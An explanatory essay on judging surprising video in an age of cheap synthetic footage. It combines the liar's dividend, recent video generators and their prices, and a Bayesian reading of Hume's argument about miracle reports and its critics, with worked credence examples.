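# Synthetic Video and Rational Belief in Footage of Improbable Events

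## Why surprising footage has become harder to judge

Synthetic video is video that a machine-learning model has generated or altered, whether or not anyone means it to deceive. A deepfake is deceptive synthetic video that falsely shows a real person or event and can pass as a recording. For most of the history of film, a convincing false recording took skill, money or a crew, so a clip of a surprising event was strong evidence that the event had happened. Anyone can now rent software that removes much of that difficulty. How far a reasonable person should still believe a surprising clip is partly an old question, which David Hume asked about reports of miracles in 1748.

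In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), President Trump at first suggested that the missile might have belonged to another country, and Iran released video as evidence that it was American. Viewers had to judge whether the video was authentic, meaning that a camera recorded it and nobody materially altered it afterwards, and whether an American missile had hit the school, as Iran claimed. Answering one question helps with the other but doesn't settle it.

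### Authentic files and true events

Even if an examiner had checked the Iranian video frame by frame and found no tampering, it could still have been a genuine recording of a Tomahawk from another day or another town, which would prove nothing about the school. Confirming the place and date would still not establish who owned the missile, because Trump's point was that the United States sells Tomahawks abroad. Answering that question would take evidence from outside the video, such as sales and launch records. If the examiner had instead found that the video was synthetic, Iran would have lost a piece of evidence, but the strike, which CBS News reports as fact, would still have happened.

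Staging can also make an unaltered recording misleading. On 1 April 1957 the BBC's current-affairs programme *Panorama* showed a Swiss family picking strands of spaghetti from trees. The crew had hung the spaghetti on the branches, and the commentary explained the harvest. Some viewers got in touch to ask how they could grow a spaghetti tree. No test of the film would have exposed the joke, because the camera had recorded what was in front of it.

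Simple editing lies somewhere in between. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, the philosophers Matthews and Kidd distinguish deepfakes, which depend on machine learning, from "shallowfakes", which are made by slowing a video down, speeding it up or tampering with its sound. Slowing down a recording of a real speech, for example, can make a sober politician seem drunk.

A fake can also lead to a true belief. In 2019 researchers in Israel produced hospital CT scans with fabricated malignant tumours and tested whether three radiologists could tell them from genuine scans. Matthews and Kidd build a thought experiment on this, in which a hacker adds false tumours to the scan of a patient who happens to have cancer. The radiologist correctly concludes from the false image that the patient has cancer. Synthetic video can also depict a real event without any malice, as when a broadcaster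 generates a reconstruction of a real rail crash.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim. The prior, written p, is the credence that an event deserves before the footage comes into account. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives the credence that the event deserves afterwards. For an event E and a piece of evidence V, it reads:

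P(E given V) = P(V given E) × p ÷ P(V)

The same line holds for the possibility that E did not happen, with 1 − p in place of p. Dividing the first line by the second makes P(V) cancel, and what remains is the rule in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are its credence divided by one minus its credence, so a credence of 0.9 means odds of 9, or nine to one in favor. The credence equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence if the event happened, divided by its chance if the event did not happen.

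Suppose the chance of finding a flatmate's umbrella wet in the hall is 0.9 if it rained this morning and 0.01 if it did not, since she occasionally rinses it. The likelihood ratio is 90. In a desert town where it rains on one morning in a hundred, the prior odds of rain are 1 to 99. Finding the umbrella wet raises them to 90 to 99, so the credence in rain goes from 0.01 to about 0.48. In a monsoon week with a prior of 0.9, the same observation raises the credence to 0.999.

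Suppose the flatmate starts rinsing the umbrella on one dry morning in ten. The likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 9. In the monsoon week the credence barely changes, from 0.999 to 0.99, but in the desert it drops from 0.48 to 0.08. More frequent false alarms reduce belief most when the event is unusual, so easy fakery matters more for footage of a miracle, a massacre or a politician's confession than for footage of traffic. If the flatmate then mentions that she rinsed the umbrella this morning, the desert credence returns to its starting value of 0.01. It doesn't fall to zero, because exposing a fake normally removes a reason for belief without supplying a reason for disbelief.

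For video, the top of the ratio is the capture rate, r, the chance that footage like this would reach the viewer if the event had happened. The bottom is the false-footage rate, f, the chance that such footage would reach the viewer if the event had not happened. Staged scenes and old clips with new captions have always contributed to f, and synthetic video adds to it.

General figures about fakery are a poor guide to f. CBS News reports that Hany Farid, a leading expert on digital manipulation, estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a particular clip has an even chance of being fake, because f depends on the subject, who posted the clip and who would gain by inventing it. It also depends on what people share. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron 2019) cites a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter in which falsehoods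 were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than accurate news. The researchers suspected that novelty explained the difference. The study covered news stories of every kind, not videos in particular, but if the pattern carries over, the clips that reach a viewer overrepresent surprising falsehoods, however many fakes exist.

### From face swaps to whole scenes

The current wave of fakes began in 2017, when a Reddit user posted a tool that put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. A desktop program called FakeApp soon let people without technical training swap faces, though it still took work. Chesney and Citron describe a *New York Times* reporter who fed it 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt and got a semi-realistic result. He needed help from someone with experience to pass as the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel. Audio editing was improving separately. Researchers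 at Adobe and Princeton built VoCo, which let an editor retype a transcript and hear the new words in the original speaker's voice.

Fakes of that period were often easy to refute because they altered existing material. In 2018 Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, appeared in a video tearing up a shooting target. Someone changed a still from it so that she seemed to be tearing up the United States Constitution. Many people believed the fakes, but Chesney and Citron say the harm stayed limited because the genuine image was already in wide circulation, journalists were paying close attention, and the fakes were poor.

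Later generators can produce a scene from a typed description or a single photograph, so a fact-checker has no source clip to compare with the false one. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) analyses 254 comments under 41 videos on Sora, OpenAI's platform for generated video. Some commenters lost track of what they were watching even though the platform is devoted to synthetic video. "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real," one wrote. Others treated correct shadows and splashes as signs of a convincing scene. The sample included only videos with ten or more comments and left out very short remarks, so it can't show how common such lapses are.

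Video generators began producing sound along with the picture in 2025. A mid-2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* lists 23 generators that do both, the earliest being OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, from September 2025. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 followed in March 2026. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* explains that Seedance generates dialogue, sound effects and several consecutive shots in one pass, which helps keep a character's face the same from one cut to the next. By November 2026, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) described sound as a baseline expectation and clips of 15 to 30 seconds as standard.

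The leading models change from month to month. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash appeared on 5 November 2026 and went to the top of both video rankings on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous outputs, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (2026). On 24 November the Chinese start-up Sand.ai launched MAGI-2, which makes 30 seconds of high-definition video with speech, effects and music in a single pass. Faisal's *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (2026) reports that within a day it had tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis ranking for video that starts from a still image. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 in sixth to eighth place on Arena's video list in mid-November, and notes that these votes measure what people like. People can prefer a clip for its beauty without mistaking it for real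 footage. Pinggy's *AI video generation* (2026) reports that OpenAI has closed the service through which developers used Sora.

Most people can now afford to make synthetic video. Google cut its prices by 30 percent with the November release, as Nangia announced in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). TrustList calculates from Google's price list, in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), that a ten-second 720p clip with sound costs about 70 cents. At 360p, which may be sharp enough for a forger imitating a shaky eyewitness clip, it costs about 23 cents. A 30-second high-definition MAGI-2 clip costs 15 yuan, or roughly two US dollars, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026).

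A good fake costs more than the list price because the user also pays for failed attempts. The DoNews testers spent about 100 yuan on a handful of trial videos. They also report creators' complaints about a lead character whose face changes between shots, noodles that twist unnaturally, and shop signs in garbled Chinese. A forger can avoid most of these problems by using a single short shot with no lettering.

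Developers are also losing control of some capable models. One of the top three video models in the November ranking that gen-ai.news describes has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Sand.ai plans to release MAGI-2 with open weights too. Running a model on a private machine bypasses the developer's filters. Chesney and Citron expected this in 2019, reasoning that deepfakes depend on knowledge, which spreads, rather than on a scarce material like enriched uranium, which governments can guard.

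### The liar's dividend

Easily made fakes also help people whom genuine footage incriminates. Chesney and Citron called this the liar's dividend. Once convincing deepfakes exist, they argue, a liar can more readily escape blame "for things that are in fact true". Someone accused on the basis of a real recording can call it a deepfake, and people who have taken warnings about deepfakes to heart are ready to doubt it. The dividend therefore grows, in their words, "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger.

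The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely claiming that a real recording is fake. A politician who persuades voters that a recording of a bribe might be synthetic has given them no reason to think the bribe never took place, yet many will dismiss the accusation as well as the recording. The term doesn't cover someone who correctly calls a deepfake fake, although an onlooker may be unable to tell the two cases apart at the time. Because guilty and innocent people can use the same words, a bare denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should move a careful listener very little. Chesney and Citron predicted the liar's dividend but had no data on whether audiences would respond as they feared.

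### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophical arguments and probability models can establish what follows from given values of r and f, and whether a recording carries some authority that a human witness lacks, but they cannot supply the values. Recognition tests, in which researchers show people or detection software a mixture of authentic and synthetic clips and count the mistakes, supply part of what is missing. These tests assess only whether a clip is synthetic, so a perfect detector would have passed the staged footage of the spaghetti harvest. Their results also become outdated quickly, because a score against the generators of 2024 is a weak guide to performance against MAGI-2.

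Experiments can test the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gets from dismissing real footage as fake. Researchers randomly assign some people to read a politician's denial, then compare their belief in the footage with that of people who didn't read it. The same design can show whether people overcorrect, lowering their belief in footage more than the evidence about fakes warrants. Survey participants have little at stake, however, and may judge a clip differently when a friend sends it during a war.

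Documented incidents come from real life, but they are a biased sample. Lists of incidents omit fakes that nobody has exposed, and genuine clips that everyone believed at once seldom make news. Incidents can therefore show that a kind of deception is possible, but not how often it occurs.

Authentication examines the file itself. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that identifies the device or program that made it and any later changes. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output so that software can recognise it. Either can establish a file's origin if it is present and intact. Its absence is much weaker evidence, because many cameras don't create provenance records and a forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark. Courts also have rules about which side must prove authenticity and to what standard.

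To conclude that the event happened, a viewer usually needs corroboration, which is support from a source whose errors are independent of any errors in the footage. Missile fragments from the school, satellite pictures from that day and hospital records would be evidence about the strike even if nobody had filmed it. Ten accounts that repost the same video add almost nothing, because if the video is wrong, all ten are wrong.

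## Hume's argument about miracle reports and its critics

David Hume published "Of Miracles" in 1748 as the tenth section of the book now called *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. He asked when a reasonable person should believe an eyewitness report of something that runs against all previous experience. His main target was religions that rest their authority on miracles, but the reasoning in the first half of the essay applies to any report of an improbable event. Later writers have used it to assess lottery results, alien abductions and infrared film from fighter jets.

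### How Hume reaches his maxim

Hume writes that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and he holds that experience is the only evidence about matters of fact. He calls an argument from uniform experience a proof. For example, everyone who has let go of a stone has seen it fall. A doctor who has seen a treatment work in most patients but not all has only what Hume calls a probability, and should expect success with some hesitation. Millican points out in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that Hume allows proofs to differ in strength and to conflict with one another, unlike mathematical proofs.

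On Hume's account, people learn from experience how far to trust testimony. Nobody can see a necessary connection between a sailor's report that a ship has sunk and the sinking itself. People trust reports because reports have mostly turned out to be true, and they should trust a particular report more or less according to the number and character of the witnesses, their manner, and whether anyone contradicts them. Schmitt (2012), in *Hume on Miracles*, breaks the argument into eight steps, and a good deal depends on this one. This step matters because if trust in witnesses and trust in the course of nature both come from experience, Hume can weigh one against the other.

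Hume argues that when a witness reports an unusual event, experience both supports the witness and counts against the story. The more unusual the event, the weaker the testimony is as evidence. He quotes the Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato". A miracle is the extreme case because Hume defines it as a violation of a law of nature. He doesn't count the sudden death of a man in apparent good health as a miracle, since people have often seen it happen, but a dead man's return to life would be one, because nobody has observed it "in any age or country". For Hume, uniform experience is therefore a full proof against a miracle before any witness has spoken.

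From this Hume draws a general maxim that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event it reports. When someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he considers whether it is more probable that the person is lying or mistaken, or that the event happened, and he rejects "the greater miracle".

Readers still disagree about how much Hume thought he had proved. In *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles*, Rockwood distinguishes two interpretations. On the first, uniform experience makes a miracle extremely improbable, but overwhelming testimony could in principle establish it. On the second, no testimony could establish a miracle against uniform experience. Hume's wording supports both. In editions before 1768, he wrote that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to a Probability", but in later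 ones he claimed only that none ever has.

### Ice, darkness and a dead queen

In 1750 Hume added to his essay on miracles the story of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), traces the story to John Locke, who told it about a king of Siam and a Dutch ambassador. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", but the prince was wrong. This is awkward for Hume because a rule that made the prince reject a true report of frost could make scientists reject true reports of anything new.

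Hume used a footnote to explain how testimony could establish frost to an Indian prince who had refused to believe reports of it. The inhabitants of Sumatra had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so frost there lay outside their experience without contradicting it. Frost was therefore extraordinary rather than miraculous, and strong testimony could establish it. Earman finds this unconvincing because every inference from experience extends from conditions people have observed to conditions they haven't, and the prince could not have known in advance that temperature was the condition that mattered. Earman adds that the prince probably had some reason to take the reports seriously, since he must have known that molten metal hardens as it cools.

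The dispute is over whether uniform experience ever justifies a prior of exactly zero. If it does, the prior odds are zero too, and no likelihood ratio can raise them. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, points out that physicists don't reason this way, since they spend a great deal of time and money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever seen. Richard Price, the friend of Thomas Bayes who arranged the publication of his essay on probability, had made a similar point against Hume in the 1760s. Price thought that if a solid object of unknown construction landed on the same face in a million throws, we could be very confident about the next throw but not certain. If the prior is small but not zero, enough evidence could persuade Hume's Indian prince, who refused to believe the first reports of frost.

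Hume's own examples leave it unclear whether he would have accepted this. In one, authors in all languages agree that total darkness covered the earth for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers bring home the same tradition from every country. Hume says the philosophers of his day should accept the event as certain and look for its causes. In the other, all the historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on the same date, lay buried for a month, and then returned and governed for three more years. Hume says he would not have "the least inclination" to believe this and would conclude that she had pretended to die.

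According to the open textbook chapter *David Hume and Miracles*, Hume accepts the darkness and rejects the queen's return because the darkness would take many more people to fake. A team in every society on earth would have to doctor the records, while a dozen people who could keep a secret might manage the queen's return. Rockwood suspects instead that Hume never regarded the darkness as a real violation of natural law, since Hume remarks that many analogies make such an event probable. The textbook's explanation is more useful for understanding video. If the strength of evidence depends on how many people would have had to cooperate to fake it, then a program that lets one person do the work of a film crew weakens video evidence even when nobody has used the program.

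In the second half of his essay on miracles, part of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume claims that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses of "unquestioned good-sense, education, and learning" to exclude delusion. He argues that people lean towards believing whatever arouses surprise and wonder because those emotions are agreeable. They also enjoy telling others, especially when they are first with the news. A religious enthusiast, he says, may know that a story is false and keep telling it "with the best intentions in the world". Hume adds that such stories abound chiefly among "ignorant and barbarous nations". That remark is partly prejudiced, but Millican finds a sounder point in it, that most believers rely on ancient accounts from a world in which magic seemed commonplace.

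These remarks are a stronger reason for caution than uniform experience alone, because they concern the rate at which false reports of wonders arise and spread. Hume had only anecdotes to support them, but the Twitter study that Chesney and Citron cite provides systematic evidence.

### Price's lottery and Laplace's two urns

Price published his main objection in *Four Dissertations* in 1767. He argued that people constantly believe reports of very improbable things on slight testimony, and are right to. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a large lottery. The odds against that number were far greater than the odds against a misprint, yet no sensible reader refuses to believe the newspaper. Price concluded that improbability alone does not weaken testimony. On his view, if a witness who has no wish to deceive is wrong one time in ten, anything he reports deserves a credence of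 0.9, however improbable it was beforehand.

Half a century later the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed where Price was right and where he was wrong. His *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) describes two urns and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten. Someone draws a ticket from the first urn, which holds tickets numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the witness announces number 79. Someone draws a ball from the second urn, which holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness announces that it is white. Both reported events had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, but the first report deserves a credence of 0.9 and the second a credence of about 0.009.

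Counting cases shows why. In 10,000 drawings from the first urn, ticket 79 comes out about 10 times, and the witness reports it correctly 9 times. In the other 9,990 drawings, he gives a false number 999 times. He has 999 false numbers to choose from and no reason to prefer any of them, so only about one of these false reports names 79. So nine of every ten reports of ticket 79 are true.

In 10,000 drawings from the second urn, the white ball also comes out about 10 times, and the witness reports it correctly 9 times. The ball is black in the other 9,990 drawings, and he again gives a false report in 999 of them. This time, the only false report he can give of a black ball is that it is white, so just 9 of the 1,008 reports of a white ball are true.

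Laplace then supposed that the witness has staked money on ticket 79, so that when he lies he names 79 one time in nine instead of one time in 999. The credence in his report drops from 0.9 to 9/120, or 0.075. Laplace noticed that the same stake would make the witness more careful to announce 79 when it was drawn, but even if he never failed to do so, the credence would reach only 10/121, or about 0.083.

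| Report | Chance of the report if true | Chance of the report if false | Likelihood ratio | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 79, witness has no stake | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 8,991 | 0.9 |
| Ticket 79, witness has money on it | 0.9 | 0.011 | 81 | 0.075 |
| White ball among 999 black | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.009 |

The witness is equally honest in every row, so his general reliability can't explain the differences. They come from the chance of this particular false report, shown in the third column. Price treated the lottery as the general rule, while Hume reasoned as though every case were like the white ball. Earman concludes that a report of a man walking on water could resemble either. If an observer who sees no miracle always sees the same empty lake, the case is close to the black and white balls. If he might see many different things, including a man hanging from a balloon by wires too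 thin to notice, the case is closer to the lottery.

People who fabricate video are usually more like the witness with money on ticket 79. They choose scenes that will make money, damage an opponent or attract an audience, rather than picking at random from everything that might have happened. False clips are therefore concentrated on a small number of striking events. A clip of an unremarkable street corner is improbable in its details, as any particular lottery number is, but there is little reason to fake it.

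### Babbage and the power of agreement

Agreement between witnesses can overcome a very low prior. Laplace imagined an urn of 100 numbered tickets and two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both announce that number 2 was drawn. Unless they colluded, the report is wrong only if both lied and both happened to choose number 2 from the 99 false numbers. The credence that number 2 was drawn is therefore 2,079/2,080, or about 0.9995. If the second witness merely repeats what the first told him, the credence is 0.9, the same as from the first witness alone.

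Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, used the same principle against Hume in a chapter of his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*, which Earman reprints from the 1838 edition. Babbage accepted the maxim but argued that testimony could satisfy it. He first estimated the improbability of a resurrection from the kind of experience Hume relied on. If people have drawn *m* balls from an urn and all were black, the chance that the next is white is 1/(*m* + 2). Babbage counted each past death without a return to life as a black ball and calculated odds of 200 billion to one against a resurrection.

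He then supposed witnesses who are wrong once in a hundred statements. If two of them don't know each other, the chance that both are wrong about the same thing is 1 in 10,000. For six such witnesses it is 1 in a trillion, a fifth of the chance of the resurrection. By the odds rule, their testimony would raise the credence in the resurrection from practically nothing to about 0.82.

Babbage generalises the result in a note at the end of his chapter. However small the prior, provided it isn't zero, some finite number of independent witnesses will outweigh it if each is right more often than wrong. Suppose the odds against the event are a million million to one, and each witness tells one falsehood for every ten truths. Thirteen witnesses make the event more probable than not. Babbage also applied a stricter test, which requires the chance that the witnesses are wrong to be smaller than the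 original chance of the miracle, and found that twenty-five would be enough.

Earman shows that the witnesses needn't be right more often than wrong. Each only has to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. If excitable witnesses would report a certain wonder with probability 0.8 when it had occurred and 0.6 when it hadn't, each report would have a likelihood ratio of only 4/3. Yet 49 independent reports from such witnesses would make a one-in-a-million event more likely than not.

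All these results depend on the witnesses being independent, and most fail if there is even a small doubt about that. Suppose there is one chance in a million that Babbage's six witnesses would have colluded on the story if no resurrection had happened. The chance that all six report it falsely then rises from one in a million million to about one in a million. Their combined likelihood ratio falls from nearly a million million to a little under a million, and the credence in the resurrection drops from 0.82 to about 0.000005. Using sixty witnesses instead of six would not help unless it also made collusion less likely. Babbage knew that his proof covered only independent witnesses, but he left collusion aside because, he said, nobody had yet collected enough facts about it for a mathematician to use.

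Earman applied this to the many people who say that aliens have abducted them. Their drawings and stories closely resemble one another, but he doubts that this supports their claims because they have all seen the same films and television programmes. Hundreds of millions of such reports wouldn't persuade him, but a piece of the spacecraft would. He also suspects that in some settings, such as faith-healing meetings, people don't meet even the weak standard of being more likely to report an event if it happened than if it didn't.

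Video raises the same difficulty. Six phone recordings of an explosion, made by strangers on different streets, used to be nearly as independent as Babbage's six witnesses. Now one person can generate six clips of an invented explosion, each from a different position, and post them from separate accounts. The clips will look independent, and a viewer who multiplies their likelihood ratios together will greatly overestimate the evidence for the explosion. Finding out who filmed each clip would help the viewer more than finding a seventh.

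### Is the maxim more than a truism?

Hume stated his maxim in words and left unclear which probabilities he meant to compare. On Earman's preferred reading, testimony establishes an event only if, given the testimony, the event is more likely to have happened than not. This is true, but it follows from the meaning of "establish". In 1993 Earman counted that in favour of his reading, since Hume had offered the maxim as a general principle. By 2000 he was calling the maxim, read this way, an "unhelpful tautology". He was agreeing with George Campbell, who had complained in 1762 that nobody had ever announced such an insignificant truth so solemnly.

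The philosophers Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel tried to give the maxim more content. On their reading, the event's prior must exceed the chance, estimated before hearing any testimony, that the witness would report the event and be wrong. This test is substantive because a person can apply it before working out the final credence. Earman accepts that testimony can't establish an event that fails the test, but proves that passing isn't enough. Suppose an event has a prior of 0.001, and a witness would report it half the time if it happened and has a 0.0007 chance of reporting it falsely. The event passes because 0.001 is larger than 0.0007. But the chance of a true report is only 0.0005, so the credence after hearing the witness is about 0.42.

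Millican traces the problem to an assumption that Hume shared with Price. Both thought that a given kind of testimony has a characteristic reliability, whatever it is about. Hume weighed that reliability against the improbability of the event, while Price thought the event was as probable as the testimony was reliable. Laplace's figures refute both views, because the same witness's report deserves a credence of 0.9 about the ticket and 0.009 about the ball. Millican notes that the maxim gives the right answer where there is only one way to be wrong, as with a medical test that reads either positive or negative. There Hume avoided a mistake that people still make when they trust a positive result for a rare disease without considering how rare it is. For a lottery with many tickets, following the maxim would mean rejecting reports that everyone should believe.

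Millican therefore proposes a revised maxim, that testimony can raise an improbable event's probability above one half only if the chance of a false report of that very event, if it didn't happen, is smaller than the event's prior. For ticket 79, the chance of a false report is about 0.0001 and the prior is 0.001, so the report can be believable. For the white ball, the chance of a false report is 0.1, a hundred times the prior, so the report isn't believable. The revised maxim holds whenever the event's prior is smaller than the chance that the event would go unreported if it happened, which is normally the case for rare events and imperfect witnesses.

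The revised maxim follows from Bayes' rule, so in one sense it too is a truism. It is more useful than Earman's version because it directs attention to something people can investigate, which is how often this particular story is told when it isn't true. Hume's remarks on wonder and enthusiasm bear on that rate, which is why Millican thinks the second half of the essay is stronger than the first. Earman also sees a need for investigation. He expects to find little credible testimony for miracles, but thinks that only case-by-case research into collective hysteria and deception can justify the expectation. For footage, the quantity corresponding to the rate of false testimony is the false-footage rate.

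The other interpretation of Hume, on which uniform experience is decisive by itself, leaves no room for such research. Rockwood cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that a full proof from experience and a full proof from testimony balance each other, so the wise response is to suspend judgement. If so, testimony could never justify belief in a miracle. Rockwood objects that past experience is a guide only to similar cases, and believers hold that divine intervention is not similar. Millican makes much the same point about Christians, who agree with Hume that the dead normally stay dead. This objection has little force against scepticism about most surprising footage, because a politician's confession or a missile strike on a school would break no law of nature, and past experience is a fair guide to how often such things happen.

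### Recordings of unidentified objects

Hume wrote before there were cameras, and his examples all involve people reporting what they saw. Smith and Jonathan (2023), in *Hume on Miracles and UFOs*, think that his argument succeeds against testimony but weakens when instruments agree. Their main case is a 2004 encounter during a training exercise of the US aircraft carrier *Nimitz*. A radar operator picked up unknown objects, and two fighter jets went to intercept them. The crews saw a white, wingless object, about 12 metres long, hovering over churning water. It rose towards one of the jets and vanished. A third pilot, Chad Underwood, then recorded something with an infrared camera. He later said that the object had dropped from 50,000 feet to about a hundred feet within seconds. Nobody reported a sonic boom, though Smith and Jonathan think a large object moving that fast would almost certainly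 have caused one.

They consider three explanations: honest error, deliberate deception, and a real violation of natural law. They argue that honest error is implausible because radar, infrared cameras and human eyes depend on different physical principles. Several laws would have to fail for all three to be wrong at once, while accepting the sighting means giving up only one. They reject deception because other countries have recorded similar objects, nobody has leaked evidence of a plot since 1947, and the American government spent years trying to debunk such stories. They conclude that the evidence for a violation is good. They want evidence from different kinds of instruments, with some agreement between them at different times.

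The comparison of laws doesn't work, because an instrument can mislead without any law failing. A radar can return a false echo, and an infrared camera can show a patch of warm air. Smith and Jonathan concede in a footnote that an infrared reading alone may not show a solid object. They should compare the event's prior probability with the combined chance of faults, misreadings and mistaken matches between one instrument's target and another's, all of which are ordinary occurrences. Underwood never saw the object he filmed, so we can only infer that it was the one the other crews saw. The paper cites an interview with him, not a radar log, as evidence of the extraordinary speed, so Hume's doubts about testimony still apply to that part of the case.

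A second difficulty is that repetition can count against calling an event a miracle. Schmitt quotes the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who holds that an exception to a law is a violation only if it doesn't recur, since a recurring exception is a reason to look for a better law. Schmitt thinks this is too strict. But if many instruments kept recording silent hypersonic objects, physicists would have good reason to revise their account of shock waves before they spoke of miracles.

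Easy fabrication hardly affects the *Nimitz* case. The encounter took place in 2004, long before anyone could generate a video from a typed description, and the Pentagon has confirmed that the recordings released in 2017 are authentic. It matters for the next case of this kind, because the reasons that Smith and Jonathan give for dismissing deception all concern a large and lasting government conspiracy. One person with a video generator needs no accomplices who might leak the secret and no coordination with other countries. With careful work, that person can also make an infrared clip, a radar display and a frightened pilot's voice that agree in every detail.

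Suppose that each of three instruments would register a real object with probability 0.9 and would register one falsely with probability 0.01. If their errors are independent, three detections together have a likelihood ratio of 729,000 in favor of the object. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone would have fabricated all three records when no object was present, the ratio falls to about 730. Adding more instruments to the same bundle of files cannot raise it above 1,000. With a prior of one in a million, the possibility of fabrication lowers the credence that the object was there from 0.42 to less than 0.001.

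Smith and Jonathan's argument still holds when separate parties keep the records and a forger would have had to gain access to all of them. For example, a navy's radar logs, a civilian air-traffic recording and another country's satellite image would have to agree and to date from before anyone knew what to imitate. Five kinds of instrument data in one anonymous upload count as a single source.

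## Probability models of what a surprising clip shows

Hume's critics showed that the credibility of a surprising report depends on how often people tell that particular story when it is false. For video, that frequency is the false-footage rate, f, and a short formula converts it into a credence. It is harder to estimate f, to decide how far to trust whoever posted the clip, and to interpret a second clip or the suspicious lack of one.

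### One clip

Suppose a video appears to show the mayor of a small town punching a heckler at a public meeting. Either the punch happened and footage of it reached the viewer, which has a chance of p × r, or there was no punch and false footage reached the viewer, which has a chance of (1 − p) × f. The credence that the punch deserves is the share of the total chance that comes from real punches:

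credence = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

If the prior p is 0.001 and the capture rate r is 0.5, then in a million such meetings the mayor throws a punch at 1,000, and real footage from 500 of those reaches the viewer. If f is 0.0001, the viewer also receives false footage from about 100 of the other 999,000 meetings. So about 500 of every 600 clips are real, and the credence is 83 percent. These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative. Nobody has measured p, r or f for an event of this kind.

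| False-footage rate, f | Real clips per million meetings | False clips per million meetings | Likelihood ratio | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 500 | 1 | 500,000 | 99.8% |
| 0.00001 | 500 | 10 | 50,000 | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 100 | 5,000 | 83% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 | 500 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 9,990 | 50 | 4.8% |

The credence falls below one half when f rises above about 0.0005, which is p times r. Millican's revised maxim requires only that f be smaller than p. A clip with an f of 0.0008 meets this requirement but warrants a credence of 38 percent, because the viewer sees footage of only half of all real punches.

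In the bottom row the clip is probably false, but it multiplies the odds of a punch by 50, raising the credence from 0.1 percent to 4.8 percent. That may be enough reason for a local reporter to call the heckler. For an ordinary event with a prior of 0.5, a clip with the same f would justify a credence of 98 percent.

The phrase "footage like this" must describe the same details in both r and f. If one real clip in fifty and one fake in fifty would show the mayor in a green tie, the tie doesn't affect the credence, because it lowers r and f by the same factor. A detail that is more common in real clips than in fakes raises the credence. Suppose builders put scaffolding on the town hall that morning, so that nearly every real clip would show it through the window, but only one forger in a hundred would know to include it. If the clip shows the scaffolding, f drops from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the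 credence rises from 4.8 percent to 83 percent. Fact-checkers who match shadows, weather and shopfronts are looking for details of this kind.

### Where false footage comes from

False footage of the punch can reach a viewer by at least three routes. Someone can put a new caption on an old clip (perhaps of a different mayor), stage the scene with a lookalike, or generate the video. For a route to succeed, someone has to try it, the result has to pass any checks it meets, and it has to reach this viewer. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives the route's contribution to f. The contributions can be added because two routes rarely succeed at once.

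| Route | Someone tries | It survives checks | It reaches the viewer | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old or miscaptioned clip | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Staged scene | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| Generated video | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Total | | | | 0.00008 |

With this total, credence in the clip of the punch should be 86 percent, and most of the remaining doubt comes from old footage. Suppose generators improve until no check can catch their output. The survival chance for generated video then rises from 0.04 to 1, f increases sevenfold to 0.00056, and the credence falls to 47 percent. If generation also becomes so cheap and easy that ten times as many people try, f increases another ninefold to about 0.005, and the credence falls to 9 percent.

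Better video generation doesn't help someone who recaptions an old clip, and it helps someone who hires a lookalike only a little. It may even draw hoaxers away from those methods, in which case the total across all routes rises by less than the figure for the generated route. Tests of whether people and software can recognise synthetic video are relevant only to the survival column, and mainly to its entry for the generated route. Whether a clip reaches a viewer depends on recommendation systems, friends, and how quickly platforms remove exposed fakes.

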